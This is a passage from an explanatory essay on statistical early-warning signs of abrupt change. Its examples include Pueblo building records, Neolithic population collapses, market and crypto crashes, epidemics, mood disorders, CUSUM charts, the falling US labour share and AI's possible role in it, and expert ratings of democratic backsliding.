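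At the end of this period, the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet, during a severe climatic downturn. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this last transformation largely to outside forces. Drought explains the earlier transformations less well, because many equally bad harvests passed without a collapse, and around the middle of the twelfth century building declined before the drought arrived.

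### From felled trees to attitudes

The researchers were interested in people's attachment to their way of life, which left no direct record. Their model treats it as a kind of collective mood:

A(next year) = tanh(P + c · A + noise)

A is the average attitude to change, from −1 (content with things as they are) to +1 (wanting change). P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with everyone else, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation of small fluctuations in A is c(1 − A²).

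If c is 1.5, people stay fairly content as their problems grow. When P rises from 0 to 0.2, A moves only from −0.86 to −0.65, but the autocorrelation climbs from 0.39 to 0.87. Just past P = 0.2, A jumps to about 0.92. If c is 0.9, opinion shifts smoothly, but autocorrelation still climbs, from about 0.25 when P is −0.5 to 0.9 when P is 0. We therefore cannot tell from a rise in autocorrelation whether a society is about to reject its customs all at once or change its mind gradually.

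Connecting this model to the beams also requires assuming that insecurity and doubt about the future disrupt ordinary building. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that tree felling is not a straightforward measure of attitudes. Independent evidence that violence increased towards the end of three of the periods supports their reading. They also considered whether people had simply become more inclined to repeat what they did the year before. That would raise autocorrelation, but they argue it would probably not raise variance.

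In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used the same record to test machine learning. They trained models on artificial copies of the earlier Pueblo periods and tested them on the later ones, labelling the first half of each period stable and the second half close to a transition. The models told the halves apart better than variance or autocorrelation did, but they may have learned whatever distinguishes the start of a building boom from its end, which need not be a loss of resilience. Across the Pueblo record, several seabed cores and an ice core, autocorrelation rose before seven of twelve transitions, about as many as expected by chance.

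### Radiocarbon dates and village sizes

Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, studied farming communities between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, whose populations grew rapidly after agriculture arrived and later collapsed. In seven of nine regions, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. IFLScience reports that warning signs appeared in the Paris Basin about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago and that the collapse came about 6,225 years ago. The first sign therefore preceded the collapse by about 575 years and the second by about 75.

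The population figures are estimates based on radiocarbon dates. Each dated bone or piece of charcoal gives a range of possible years, and researchers add up the ranges from many samples to produce a curve, assuming that more people leave more remains. A single range can span a century or more, so neighbouring points on the curve draw on the same samples and resemble each other regardless of how the population changed.

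The number of samples also depends on money. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* points out that a well-funded project may date many samples from one site while a hurried rescue dig dates one or two from another of similar size. Archaeologists can correct for this by merging dates from the same site that lie close together, but then a hamlet counts as much as a town. The paper also describes a comparison of merged radiocarbon dates with counts of dwellings. The two agreed in general but differed significantly in their short-term rates of change, and early-warning indicators are computed from these short-term movements.

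Downey and colleagues simulated uneven sampling, the decay of old remains and errors in converting radiocarbon ages to calendar years, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the pattern. The collapses themselves are better supported, because settlement counts also show Neolithic booms and busts, according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pueblo regions that faced the same droughts in the thirteenth century. Around Zuni, people moved within a generation from small scattered houses into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms, but they stayed in the region. At Mesa Verde, perhaps 20,000 people left the core area and never returned to live there year-round.

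The researchers had only one value for every 50 years, too few to compute autocorrelation, so they measured how much settlements differed in size, using surveys of more than 2,500 dwellings. These differences grew before both transformations and peaked higher at Mesa Verde. Variation in the size of public plazas increased greatly at Mesa Verde but hardly changed at Zuni.

Spielmann and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to religious and political institutions. Buildings that only a few people could use fell from 61% of communal structures at Zuni in about 1100 to none by about 1300. At Mesa Verde their share was still 44% shortly before the region emptied. Zuni's leaders seem to have brought people together, while Mesa Verde split into factions.

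Two regions are too few to establish this explanation, and the warning was partly the change itself, already under way. Variation in settlement size peaked at Zuni because the first large villages had already appeared, and plaza sizes at Mesa Verde diverged while emigration was already increasing. The two Pueblo studies also differ on whether there was a warning before the final departure from the region. Spielmann and colleagues found one in the sizes of villages and plazas, but the tree-felling record showed none. An analyst at the time would have needed to know which of these to watch.

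### Share prices and currencies

Markets provide far more data, and crashes happen often enough to test an indicator repeatedly. But traders quickly exploit any predictable movement, so a price behaves much like a random walk, which has no usual level to return to, and more data cannot change that. As one would expect, Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020), in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, found that the standard deviation of cryptocurrency prices rose steadily around the boom and crash of 2017 and 2018, but autocorrelation was high throughout and gave no warning.

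Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, using daily values of five American and European share indices. Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, variance in the Dow Jones index rose strongly, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. They infer that the markets had not approached a tipping point, and that random shocks had instead grown stronger until one caused a crash.

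They then searched 115 years of the Dow Jones and found 16 periods in which variance and a related indicator rose almost without interruption, with a tau above 0.9. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were false alarms. The smaller crises include the oil shock of 1973, which followed a war and an embargo, and a crisis in Israel in 1983. It is hard to see how American share prices could have foreshadowed either, so there may have been more than seven false alarms. The useful alarms came from three months to five years ahead, and an investor who sold at the start of the longest one would have missed most of the 1990s boom.

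Other researchers disagree even about individual crashes. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found slowing before the 1987 crash, but their results for the Asian crisis of 1997 and the crashes of 2000 and 2008 were mixed or insignificant. Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016), in *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, report mixed results for eleven stock markets around the 2008 crisis.

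The most favourable evidence comes from currencies. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* (Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong, 2018) analysed the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the Japanese yen, using prices 15 to 30 seconds apart. Large moves, defined as the biggest 5%, were between 1.73 and 11.93 times as likely shortly after a warning as at other times, depending on the currency and the indicator.

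The signals depended on frequent data. Many of the warnings disappeared when the researchers kept only one price every few minutes, and most of those in the later Australian dollar record disappeared at intervals longer than ten minutes. The researchers suspect that infrequent data explain many of the failures in other fields. Social statistics are often published only once a year, so they would have the same problem if the changes of interest took months.

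The study's success was probably smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Wen and colleagues chose the best window lengths and other settings for each record, then measured performance on the same record. Turbulent days also tend to cluster in any market, so high variance can predict a large move even if nothing is slowing down. Variance gave the largest ratio, 11.93, and autocorrelation for the Swiss franc gave the smallest. In most tests the chance of a large move after a warning was above 10%, but many warnings would still have been false.

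### Seven crypto crashes

*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) shows how convincing a single crash can look. It examines seven crashes in bitcoin perpetual futures between 2022 and 2025. These contracts let traders bet with borrowed money. If the price moves too far against a trader, the exchange automatically closes the position, and the forced sale pushes the price further and triggers more forced sales. On 10 October 2025, after an unexpected announcement of American tariffs on China, this loop closed positions worth more than $19 billion within hours.

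Garcia Seuma began with that crash and computed the indicators under 39 combinations of window length and other settings. Autocorrelation rose significantly in the price in only four combinations, but in the balance between buyers and sellers in 29. In the crash of August 2024, the price gave a signal in 28 combinations and the balance between buyers and sellers in one. This reversal did not fit the theory, suggested by the first crash, that the market's weakness showed up in traders' positions before it reached the price.

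| Crash | Share of combinations in which price autocorrelation rose significantly |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% |
| November 2022 | 67% |
| August 2024 | 72% |
| December 2024 | 79% |
| February 2025 | 3% |
| April 2025 | 85% |
| October 2025 | 10% |

The two crashes without a price signal both followed sudden news about tariffs. Garcia Seuma suggests that the other five built up over hours or days, which left time for slowing to appear. This explanation fits the theory of shocks, but Garcia Seuma formed it after seeing the seven results and stresses that only new crashes can test it.

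Even the five positive results may be weak. For August 2024 the median tau was only 0.05, a barely visible rise. With so many overlapping windows, a trend that small can pass an ordinary significance test when nothing has changed.

Before all six crashes with suitable data, the variance of the balance between buyers and sellers fell, the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts. Garcia Seuma compared these falls in variance with 300 ordinary dates and found that chance was very unlikely to explain all six together. But two of the six were no more extreme than falls on many of the ordinary dates, so the pattern would be a poor warning sign for any particular crash.

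### No negative results

The 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues includes 229 papers that applied an indicator to real data, of which 12% (about 27) were in the social sciences. These papers covered finance and shifts in areas such as politics, social behaviour and transport. None reported a negative result.

The lack of negative results among the 27 social science papers is weak evidence that the indicators work. Only 3.4% of papers in all fields were negative, so a group of 27 would contain none about 40% of the time even if social scientists failed as often as everyone else. A paper that found a rise in variance but no slowing, as Guttal and colleagues did, would also count as mixed rather than negative. The lack of negative results therefore reflects how researchers search and publish more than whether societies show warning signs.

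### Epidemics

The theory suits infectious disease better than it suits markets, because epidemiologists know the threshold. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. A disease can spread on its own when R is above 1. Below 1, outbreaks die out, although travellers may keep bringing in new cases.

Suppose people are infectious for five days on average and one infected traveller arrives every ten days. The standard model of such outbreaks gives these values for the number of people infected at any one time:

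| R | Average | Variance | Autocorrelation a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 50 | 0.87 |

Both indicators rise well before R reaches 1. The average rises too, so a health agency that only counted cases would also have a warning. The threshold is smooth, with no jump, like the one the starved water fleas probably crossed.

Malaria in the Kenyan highlands is a favourable case for early-warning indicators. Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, computed ten statistics using case records from before the disease returned. Nine rose as predicted, and five, including variance and lag-1 autocorrelation, rose more than chance would explain.

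Results for COVID-19 were less consistent. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, analysed daily cases in 24 countries. Combinations of variance, autocorrelation and skewness could anticipate surges, but their reliability varied from wave to wave. Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, found that the indicators worked for COVID-19 if transmission had increased slowly and the noise had few extreme values. Transmission often increased quickly instead. If R is 0.8 and people are infectious for five days, an outbreak takes 25 days to shrink to about a third of its size. Lifting a lockdown or the arrival of a new variant can push R above 1 in less time than that.

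Changes in testing can also produce a false warning. Suppose R stays at 0.8 in the example above, but the share of infections that tests detect rises from 20% to 60%. The variance of recorded cases grows almost sixfold, and their autocorrelation a week apart rises from 0.42 to 0.67. Because both indicators rise, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Other illnesses with similar symptoms can also make an approaching epidemic harder to detect. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) describes simulated measles outbreaks among such illnesses. The indicators worked despite imperfect tests as long as the other infections were few. When those infections came in large waves, imperfect tests could no longer distinguish an approaching epidemic from ordinary conditions.

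### Depression and bipolar disorder

A person's mood also recovers from small disturbances, such as an argument or a bad night. Psychologists can use phones to ask people how they feel several times a day, which gives them much denser data than archaeologists have.

*Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* (Wichers, Groot and colleagues, 2016) reports on a man with a history of depression who rated his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days while he reduced his antidepressant dose. Autocorrelation and variance rose before his symptoms returned. The pattern can occur in one person, but a single case cannot show how often it precedes a relapse or how often it appears in patients who stay well.

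In *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022) asked 20 patients to answer questions five times a day for four months. Eleven went through one or two changes into mania or depression. A rise in autocorrelation increased the probability of such a change from about a third to a little under half, while a rise in standard deviation made little difference.

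That is only a little information. It corresponds to a warning that is about 1.7 times as common before a change as at other times. In a clinic where 5% of patients relapse in a given month, such a warning would raise a patient's risk only to about 8%, which might justify a phone call but hardly a change of medication.

### What makes social records harder

Data on people have all the problems of lake and climate records, and some of those problems are worse. Series are short relative to the pace of change. A national statistic that began in 1950 has fewer than 80 yearly values, enough for one 60-year window of the kind used for the Pueblo record. Statistical offices also revise definitions, such as who counts as unemployed, and a revision can alter the size and persistence of the fluctuations.

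Policy also changes the fluctuations. From 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the franc from rising beyond a fixed rate against the euro by buying as many euros as necessary. By late 2014, these purchases were keeping the exchange rate almost still. On 15 January 2015 the bank stopped enforcing the limit, and the franc rose by well over 10% within a day. An analyst who had taken the low variance as a sign of safety would have been badly wrong. The bank's purchases would have been a more useful indicator than the exchange rate.

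The most distinctive difficulty is that depositors, voters and patients, unlike lakes, may respond to a published warning. If a regulator announces that a bank looks fragile, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The warning then counts as a success, even if the bank would have survived without it.

An indicator will look less accurate than it is if its warnings prompt effective action. Suppose a health agency watches 100 districts, 20 of which are heading for an outbreak, and its indicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It raises 24 alarms, 16 of them correct. If the agency then prevents half of those 16 outbreaks, only eight alarms are followed by an outbreak, and the share of alarms that appear correct falls from 67% to 33%. If it prevents all 16, all 24 alarms appear false, and the only outbreaks are the four that the indicator missed.

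These studies of villages, markets and patients avoid this problem because the researchers computed the indicators afterwards, when nobody could act on them. They therefore cannot show how the indicators would perform once people relied on them. To find out, an agency would have to compute the indicator everywhere, release the alarms only in randomly chosen places, and compare the outcomes. For a disease outbreak or a failing bank, that would mean withholding a warning that might be right.

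## Telling a slow trend from noise

Leaving the trend in the record and watching the level is a simpler way to detect gradual drift than computing autocorrelation or variance. It requires no theory of tipping points, and it requires little statistics when the change is large, as with the decline of cash in Sweden. Changes that are small compared with a record's ordinary ups and downs are harder to detect, because a few bad years in a row can look like the start of a decline.

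### How long a trend takes to show

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of data an analyst needs to detect a steady trend. They had atmospheric records in mind, such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation, but their approximation applies to any series:

years = [3.3 × (noise / yearly change) × √((1 + a) / (1 − a))]^(2/3)

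The noise is the standard deviation of the fluctuations around the trend, and a is their lag-1 autocorrelation.

The standard error of an estimated trend is the noise times the square-root term, divided by years^(3/2). It shrinks quickly as the record lengthens because a longer record has more observations, spread over more time. Analysts usually accept a trend as real when the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero. Because estimates vary, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors from zero to have a 90% chance of passing that test. Setting the yearly change equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for the years gives the formula.

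The square-root term is needed because an observation that resembles the previous one adds little new information. If a is 0.8, the term equals 3, which has the same effect as tripling the noise.

Suppose a town records the share of residents' shopping trips that go to its high street each month. The share falls by 0.1 percentage points a year, and the monthly noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the noise is uncorrelated from month to month (a = 0), detecting the decline takes about 7 years. If a is 0.8, it takes about 15 years, and the high street has lost 1.5 points by then. An analyst who accepts an even chance of detection can replace the factor of 3.3 in the formula with 2, which shortens the 15 years to 11.

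These figures hold for monthly data. Many social statistics have only one observation a year. If the noise and autocorrelation are the same, the noise term must then be multiplied by √12, and the figures become about 17 and 35 years.

Slower recovery, a warning sign of a tipping point, also makes a trend harder to detect, because it raises both the noise and the autocorrelation in the formula. In the high-street example, if the autocorrelation a is 0.5, the trend takes about 11 years to detect. If the recovery rate then falls to a quarter of its value, a rises to 0.84, the noise doubles to 1.2 points, and the same trend takes about 26 years to detect.

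This delay applies to a trend of fixed size. In the standard model of a tipping point, a weaker pull toward the system's usual state delays detection but also lets the driver shift that state faster, and the two effects cancel. The delay therefore matters most where something other than the strength of this pull sets the pace of the trend.

The formula also assumes that fluctuations eventually fade. In a random walk with a trend, they are permanent, and the standard error of the estimated trend shrinks only with the square root of the record's length. If the random steps have a standard deviation of 0.6 points a year and the drift is 0.1 points a year, a 90% chance of detection requires about 390 years of data. Sampling more often would not shorten this. An analyst with a few decades of data can seldom tell whether shocks to a society fade slowly or never, although this determines whether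 detection takes decades or centuries.

Weatherhead and colleagues also examined records in which an instrument or a definition changes partway through. Allowing for a jump of unknown size halfway through the record makes detection take roughly 50% longer. Ignoring the jump is worse because it biases the trend. For example, a spurious drop of half a point in the middle of a 15-year record adds 0.05 points a year to the measured decline, half the real decline in the high-street example.

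The waiting time is itself uncertain, because a is hard to estimate from a short record. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years, but with only two years of monthly data to estimate a, the plausible range would run from 9 to 20 years. At 14 American stations, the trends in ultraviolet radiation that Weatherhead and colleagues expected would take 25 to 97 years to detect. They conclude that detecting the trends likely to occur in nature takes several decades of good data.

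### Checking every new figure

The formula gives the length of record needed for a single test. An agency watching for a decline tests each new figure as it arrives, and every test adds another chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Factories have long faced this problem, because machines can drift out of adjustment. One solution is to judge each measurement alone and raise an alarm only if it lies very far from normal. This catches large faults but ignores runs of slightly odd readings. According to the statistical software maker JMP, such a chart takes about 44 observations on average to flag a lasting shift of one standard deviation. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart takes about 10 and gives slightly fewer false alarms.

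To watch for a decline, the analyst expresses each reading as the number of standard deviations by which it falls below normal, and keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reading − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance, usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect. In normal conditions the readings average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total down. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the total returns to zero whenever the evidence vanishes and passes the alarm level only when deviations persist.

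A cumulative sum chart subtracts 0.5 from each reading, measured in standard deviations from normal, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below 0. Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.5 give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5, 1.6, 2.2 and 3.2. With an alarm level of 3, the chart signals at the seventh reading, although no reading was even two standard deviations from normal.

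Tables published by the software company SAS give the average performance of this chart. The last three columns show how many observations it needs to flag a lasting shift, with the size of the shift measured in standard deviations (SD).

| Alarm level | Observations per false alarm | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 0.5 SD | Shift of 0.25 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 17 | 39 |
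| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 | 77 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 | 142 |

Raising the alarm level from 2 to 5 makes false alarms 24 times rarer. The chart then takes a little over twice as long to catch a shift of one standard deviation, but almost eight times as long to catch a shift a quarter that size. An agency can therefore reduce false alarms with a fairly small added delay if it is looking for large changes, but only with a long one if it is looking for small changes.

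Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the theory behind this trade-off. When false alarms are very rare, no method can have an average delay much shorter than

delay = ln(observations per false alarm) / (shift² / 2)

with the shift in standard deviations, and the CUSUM chart comes close to this limit. For one false alarm per 100 observations, the formula gives about 9 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 37 for half that shift. One false alarm in 100 is too frequent for the approximation to be accurate, and the SAS figures for a similar rate are 6.4 and 17. With yearly data, that still means waiting 6 years for the larger shift and 17 for the smaller one.

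Those delays assume independent observations. If a is 0.8, a careful analyst first removes the predictable part of each reading, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation then becomes a shift of about a third of a standard deviation in what remains. With an alarm level of 3, this increases the delay from about 6 observations to between 17 and 39. An analyst who ignores the autocorrelation will get quicker alarms, but many more of them will be false.

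An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. Statisticians ran CUSUM charts on the death records of 1,009 British family doctors for 1993 to 1999, and 12 doctors set off the alarm. One of them was Harold Shipman, who had been murdering his patients. Investigators found that many of the other 11 doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained much of the excess deaths.

### American workers' share of income

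The *labour share* is the percentage of output that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of businesses and other property. Many analysts watch the labour share for signs of AI's economic effects, and it has a long official record.

In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), the economist Joel Prakken explains why AI should lower the labour share. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them. If machinery per worker rises only in proportion to the fall in its relative price, the ratio of spending on machines to spending on labour stays the same, and so does the labour share. AI agents can replace some workers almost perfectly, so firms should switch to them more than proportionately as their price falls, and the labour share should drop.

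The labour share of American businesses outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A falling share doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. Over the same year, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.1%.

Every quarter from late 2025 onwards brought a record low when the agency first published it, and revisions then moved most of the figures:

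| Quarter | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | above 54.1% (implied) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8%, then at least 53.0% (implied) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | due on 8 December |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 53.8% as the lowest value in its series on workers' share of income. Hiring Lab (2026), the research group of the job site Indeed, then described 54.1% as a new low, which implies that the agency had raised the earlier figure. The agency later cut the 54.1% to 53.7%. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the second-quarter figure as 52.8% by September. The agency must have raised that figure too if 53.0% was the lowest on record in November.

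The labour share has fallen by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points a year since 2000, so a single revision can be as large as a typical year's decline. The November release also revised the figures for output and pay as far back as 2021, and those revisions cover almost the whole period in which AI could have had an effect.

The official series clearly shows a long decline in the US labor share. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Barr of the Federal Reserve as saying that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Scheid's *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020.

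Suppose the noise is 0.6 points and the autocorrelation between quarters is 0.8. With quarterly data, the noise must be multiplied by √3, so a decline of 0.35 points a year takes about ten years to detect. The record since 2000 is more than twice that long. A CUSUM chart with the 1990s as its normal level would have signaled a change in the 2000s and kept signaling one ever since, so it could not provide any information about AI.

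To detect an effect of AI, an analyst has to test whether the decline has sped up since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI has added 0.2 points a year to the earlier decline, detecting the change would take about 14 years with the same noise, or about 9 if the analyst knows exactly how the share would have moved without AI. After four years, even with that knowledge, the analyst could detect only an extra fall of about 0.6 points a year or more, which would mean AI had almost tripled the speed of the decline.

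### Why analysts disagree about AI

Economists attribute the long decline in American workers' share of economic output to a mix of weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Globalisation is another common explanation. Part of the disagreement about AI is over definitions, which more data will not settle.

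The Commerce Department publishes another measure, which compares employees' pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the figure for the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the only year below half since 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure leaves out government, non-profit bodies and households, and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. The two levels are therefore not comparable, and a fall below half in the Commerce Department's measure does not mean that the Bureau's has crossed the same threshold.

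Prakken argues that the official labour share has the wrong denominator, because it includes sales taxes and import duties, which go to the government rather than to workers or owners. Suppose businesses produce 100 units of output, of which 10 go to these taxes and 54 to workers. The official share is 54%, but workers get 60% of the 90 units left after tax. If new tariffs raise the taxes to 11.5 and workers still get 60% of the remainder, the official share drops by almost a point, to 53.1%, although workers and owners divide their income exactly as before.

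With this correction, Prakken finds that the share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared. This is the strongest evidence against an AI effect so far, because tariffs rose while the official share was setting records. But the evidence ends with the first quarter of 2026, before the official share dropped below 53.7%. Prakken also acknowledges that the economy-wide average may hide early effects in vulnerable industries.

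Tax law also distorts the labour share. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes work by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on firms whose owners work in them, such as medical and legal practices. Many of these owners now take their earnings as profit because tax rules favour it. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share since 2000 to this relabelling, which doesn't reduce the owners' income or influence.

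In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compare the latest fall in the labour share, the share of output going to pay, with earlier ones. They report that before 2000 the share typically rose in a recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. The latest decline, which had taken the share 1.6 points below its level before the pandemic, looked much like the early part of that cycle. The share fell within industries, and shifts of activity towards industries with low labour shares contributed almost nothing.

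AI would cause a fall within industries if firms replaced staff with software, but so would weaker unions and greater market power, so the finding doesn't favour any of these explanations. Richard Audoly, one of the researchers, told Scheid that the share seems to be coming down across all industries. That counts slightly against AI, since some industries have adopted it much faster than others. However, the New York comparison of industries stops in 2024, so it doesn't cover the record lows of 2026.

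Other analysts see an effect of AI in the figures. Scheid quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, who points to heavy spending on data centres whose returns go largely to shareholders. James Knightley of the bank ING says that AI has raised productivity and let many firms delay or reduce hiring. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither analyst estimates how much of the decline they explain.

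Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the labour share's decline largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and restraint in hiring. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer firms, and he sees no reason why the labour share should stop falling at 50%.

Comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not would be more informative than another record low in the labour share, because recessions and tariffs would tend to affect both groups similarly. Such comparisons need data on AI use and its effects, which the labour share does not provide.

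The cause matters as much as the trend because it determines the remedy. If firms are replacing workers with AI, a government might tax capital more heavily or give workers a stake in it. That policy would address a problem that doesn't exist if owners are relabelling their pay. More than two decades after the decline began, economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

### Detecting a loss in time

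A correct alarm is useful only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time until reversal becomes hard

The last two terms on the left depend on which driver people can change. In the model fishery, the same alarm came in time to limit angling but too late to restore the shoreline. The first term, the time needed to detect the decline, follows from the trend formula. Doubling the speed of a decline cuts this time by only 37%, but halves the time until the loss reaches any given size.

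The table applies this to the high-street example with an autocorrelation of 0.8. It assumes that the town needs ten years after detection to agree on a policy and see it work.

| Yearly loss (points) | Years to detect | Loss when detected | Loss when the policy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

Suppose the high street becomes hard to revive once it has lost 3 points, because too many shops have closed. The town detects all four declines before that point, but its policy takes effect in time only for the two slower ones. In the two faster declines, most of the damage happens after detection, while people are still deciding what to do or waiting for the policy to work.

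Better statistics can shorten only the first of the three delays. In the row for 0.2 points a year, the town has 15 years before the loss reaches 3 points and needs almost 20. A lower standard of proof could save about three of those years, but it would cause more false alarms and the town would still be too late. The town could save more time by agreeing in advance how to respond to an alarm, as Pace's team did before fertilising its lake.

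Towns can easily promise in advance to act on a chart's signal when the response is easy to undo, such as a temporary cut in parking charges. They will hesitate to make the same promise about rebuilding a shopping district, because the chart may be wrong. In the fastest decline, detection takes six years and the loss reaches 3 points after seven and a half. A policy that needs more than 18 months to agree and take effect therefore has to be started before the trend is detected if it is to work before the loss reaches that level.

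## Expert ratings and public perception of gradual decline

Many losses can't be tracked with a regular statistic like the labour share. For example, no statistical office publishes a quarterly figure for how freely judges can rule against a government, so researchers ask experts on the country to rate that freedom. Experts can combine scattered evidence that no single data series contains. But their standards may change over the years, and in the data a change in standards looks the same as a change in the country.

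Political scientists have argued about this problem in research on *democratic backsliding*, the piecemeal erosion of democracy under elected governments.

### Counting events or asking experts

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,000 experts specific questions about countries they know, such as how much the authorities harass journalists. The experts answer mostly on scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Usually five to ten experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. The world average rose steeply in the 1990s and declined modestly in the 2010s.

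In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) asked whether the democratic decline seen in expert ratings also appears in facts that require little judgement. They reasoned that leaders who undermine democracy mostly do so to stay in power, so if democracy were eroding widely, ruling parties should win more elections.

| What they counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| Elections the ruling party lost | No clear trend since about 2000 |
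| Winners' share of votes and seats | Slightly lower in recent years |
| Leaders who tried to evade a term limit, 2000–2018 | 60 of 234, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

They also combined twelve measures, mostly about elections, into one index. In 2020 it was close to its highest level ever. When they weighted countries by population, the index began to fall around 2018, but mainly because of India and China.

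Little and Meng do not deny that countries such as Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, but they argue that the evidence is too weak to support claims of a global decline. They concede that a steady rate of incumbent defeats could hide erosion if incumbents have governed worse, and so deserved to lose more often, while tilting elections further in their favour. They knew of no evidence that this had happened.

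Defenders of expert ratings reply that modern leaders avoid the events Little and Meng counted. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that today's leaders weaken courts, the press and civic groups while elections continue. Little and Meng themselves cite a finding that takeovers by elected leaders caused about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90% in more recent years, with military coups causing the rest.

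Knutsen and colleagues also object that many of the twelve measures have very low thresholds. One scores competition for parliament in seven steps, and the bottom five all describe parliaments in which the opposition has no seats. A healthy democracy could deteriorate a long way without its score falling. Measures can also mean different things in different countries. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa abolished term limits to seek a third term, while Türkiye under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them as part of centralising power.

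An observable measure can also lose its value once leaders know about it. Some analysts look for fraud in the digits of official vote counts, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. After researchers publicised the method, officials could randomise the digits.

A compromise is to find the observable facts that best predict the expert ratings, then see what those facts imply for recent years. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) did this for three well-known indices and found backsliding that started later and was less pronounced than some of the original ratings suggest. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply to their critics, Little and Meng note that everyone in the debate agrees some countries are backsliding, and that the dispute is about the size of the global trend.

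### How a changing standard makes a trend

In Little and Meng's model, the change in the average rating equals the real change plus the change in any bias the experts share. Suppose the experts' answers to a question on a 0-to-4 scale typically differ by 0.9 points, about as much as V-Dem's do. With five experts per country, the standard error is about 0.4 for one country's average and about 0.03 for the average across 170 countries.

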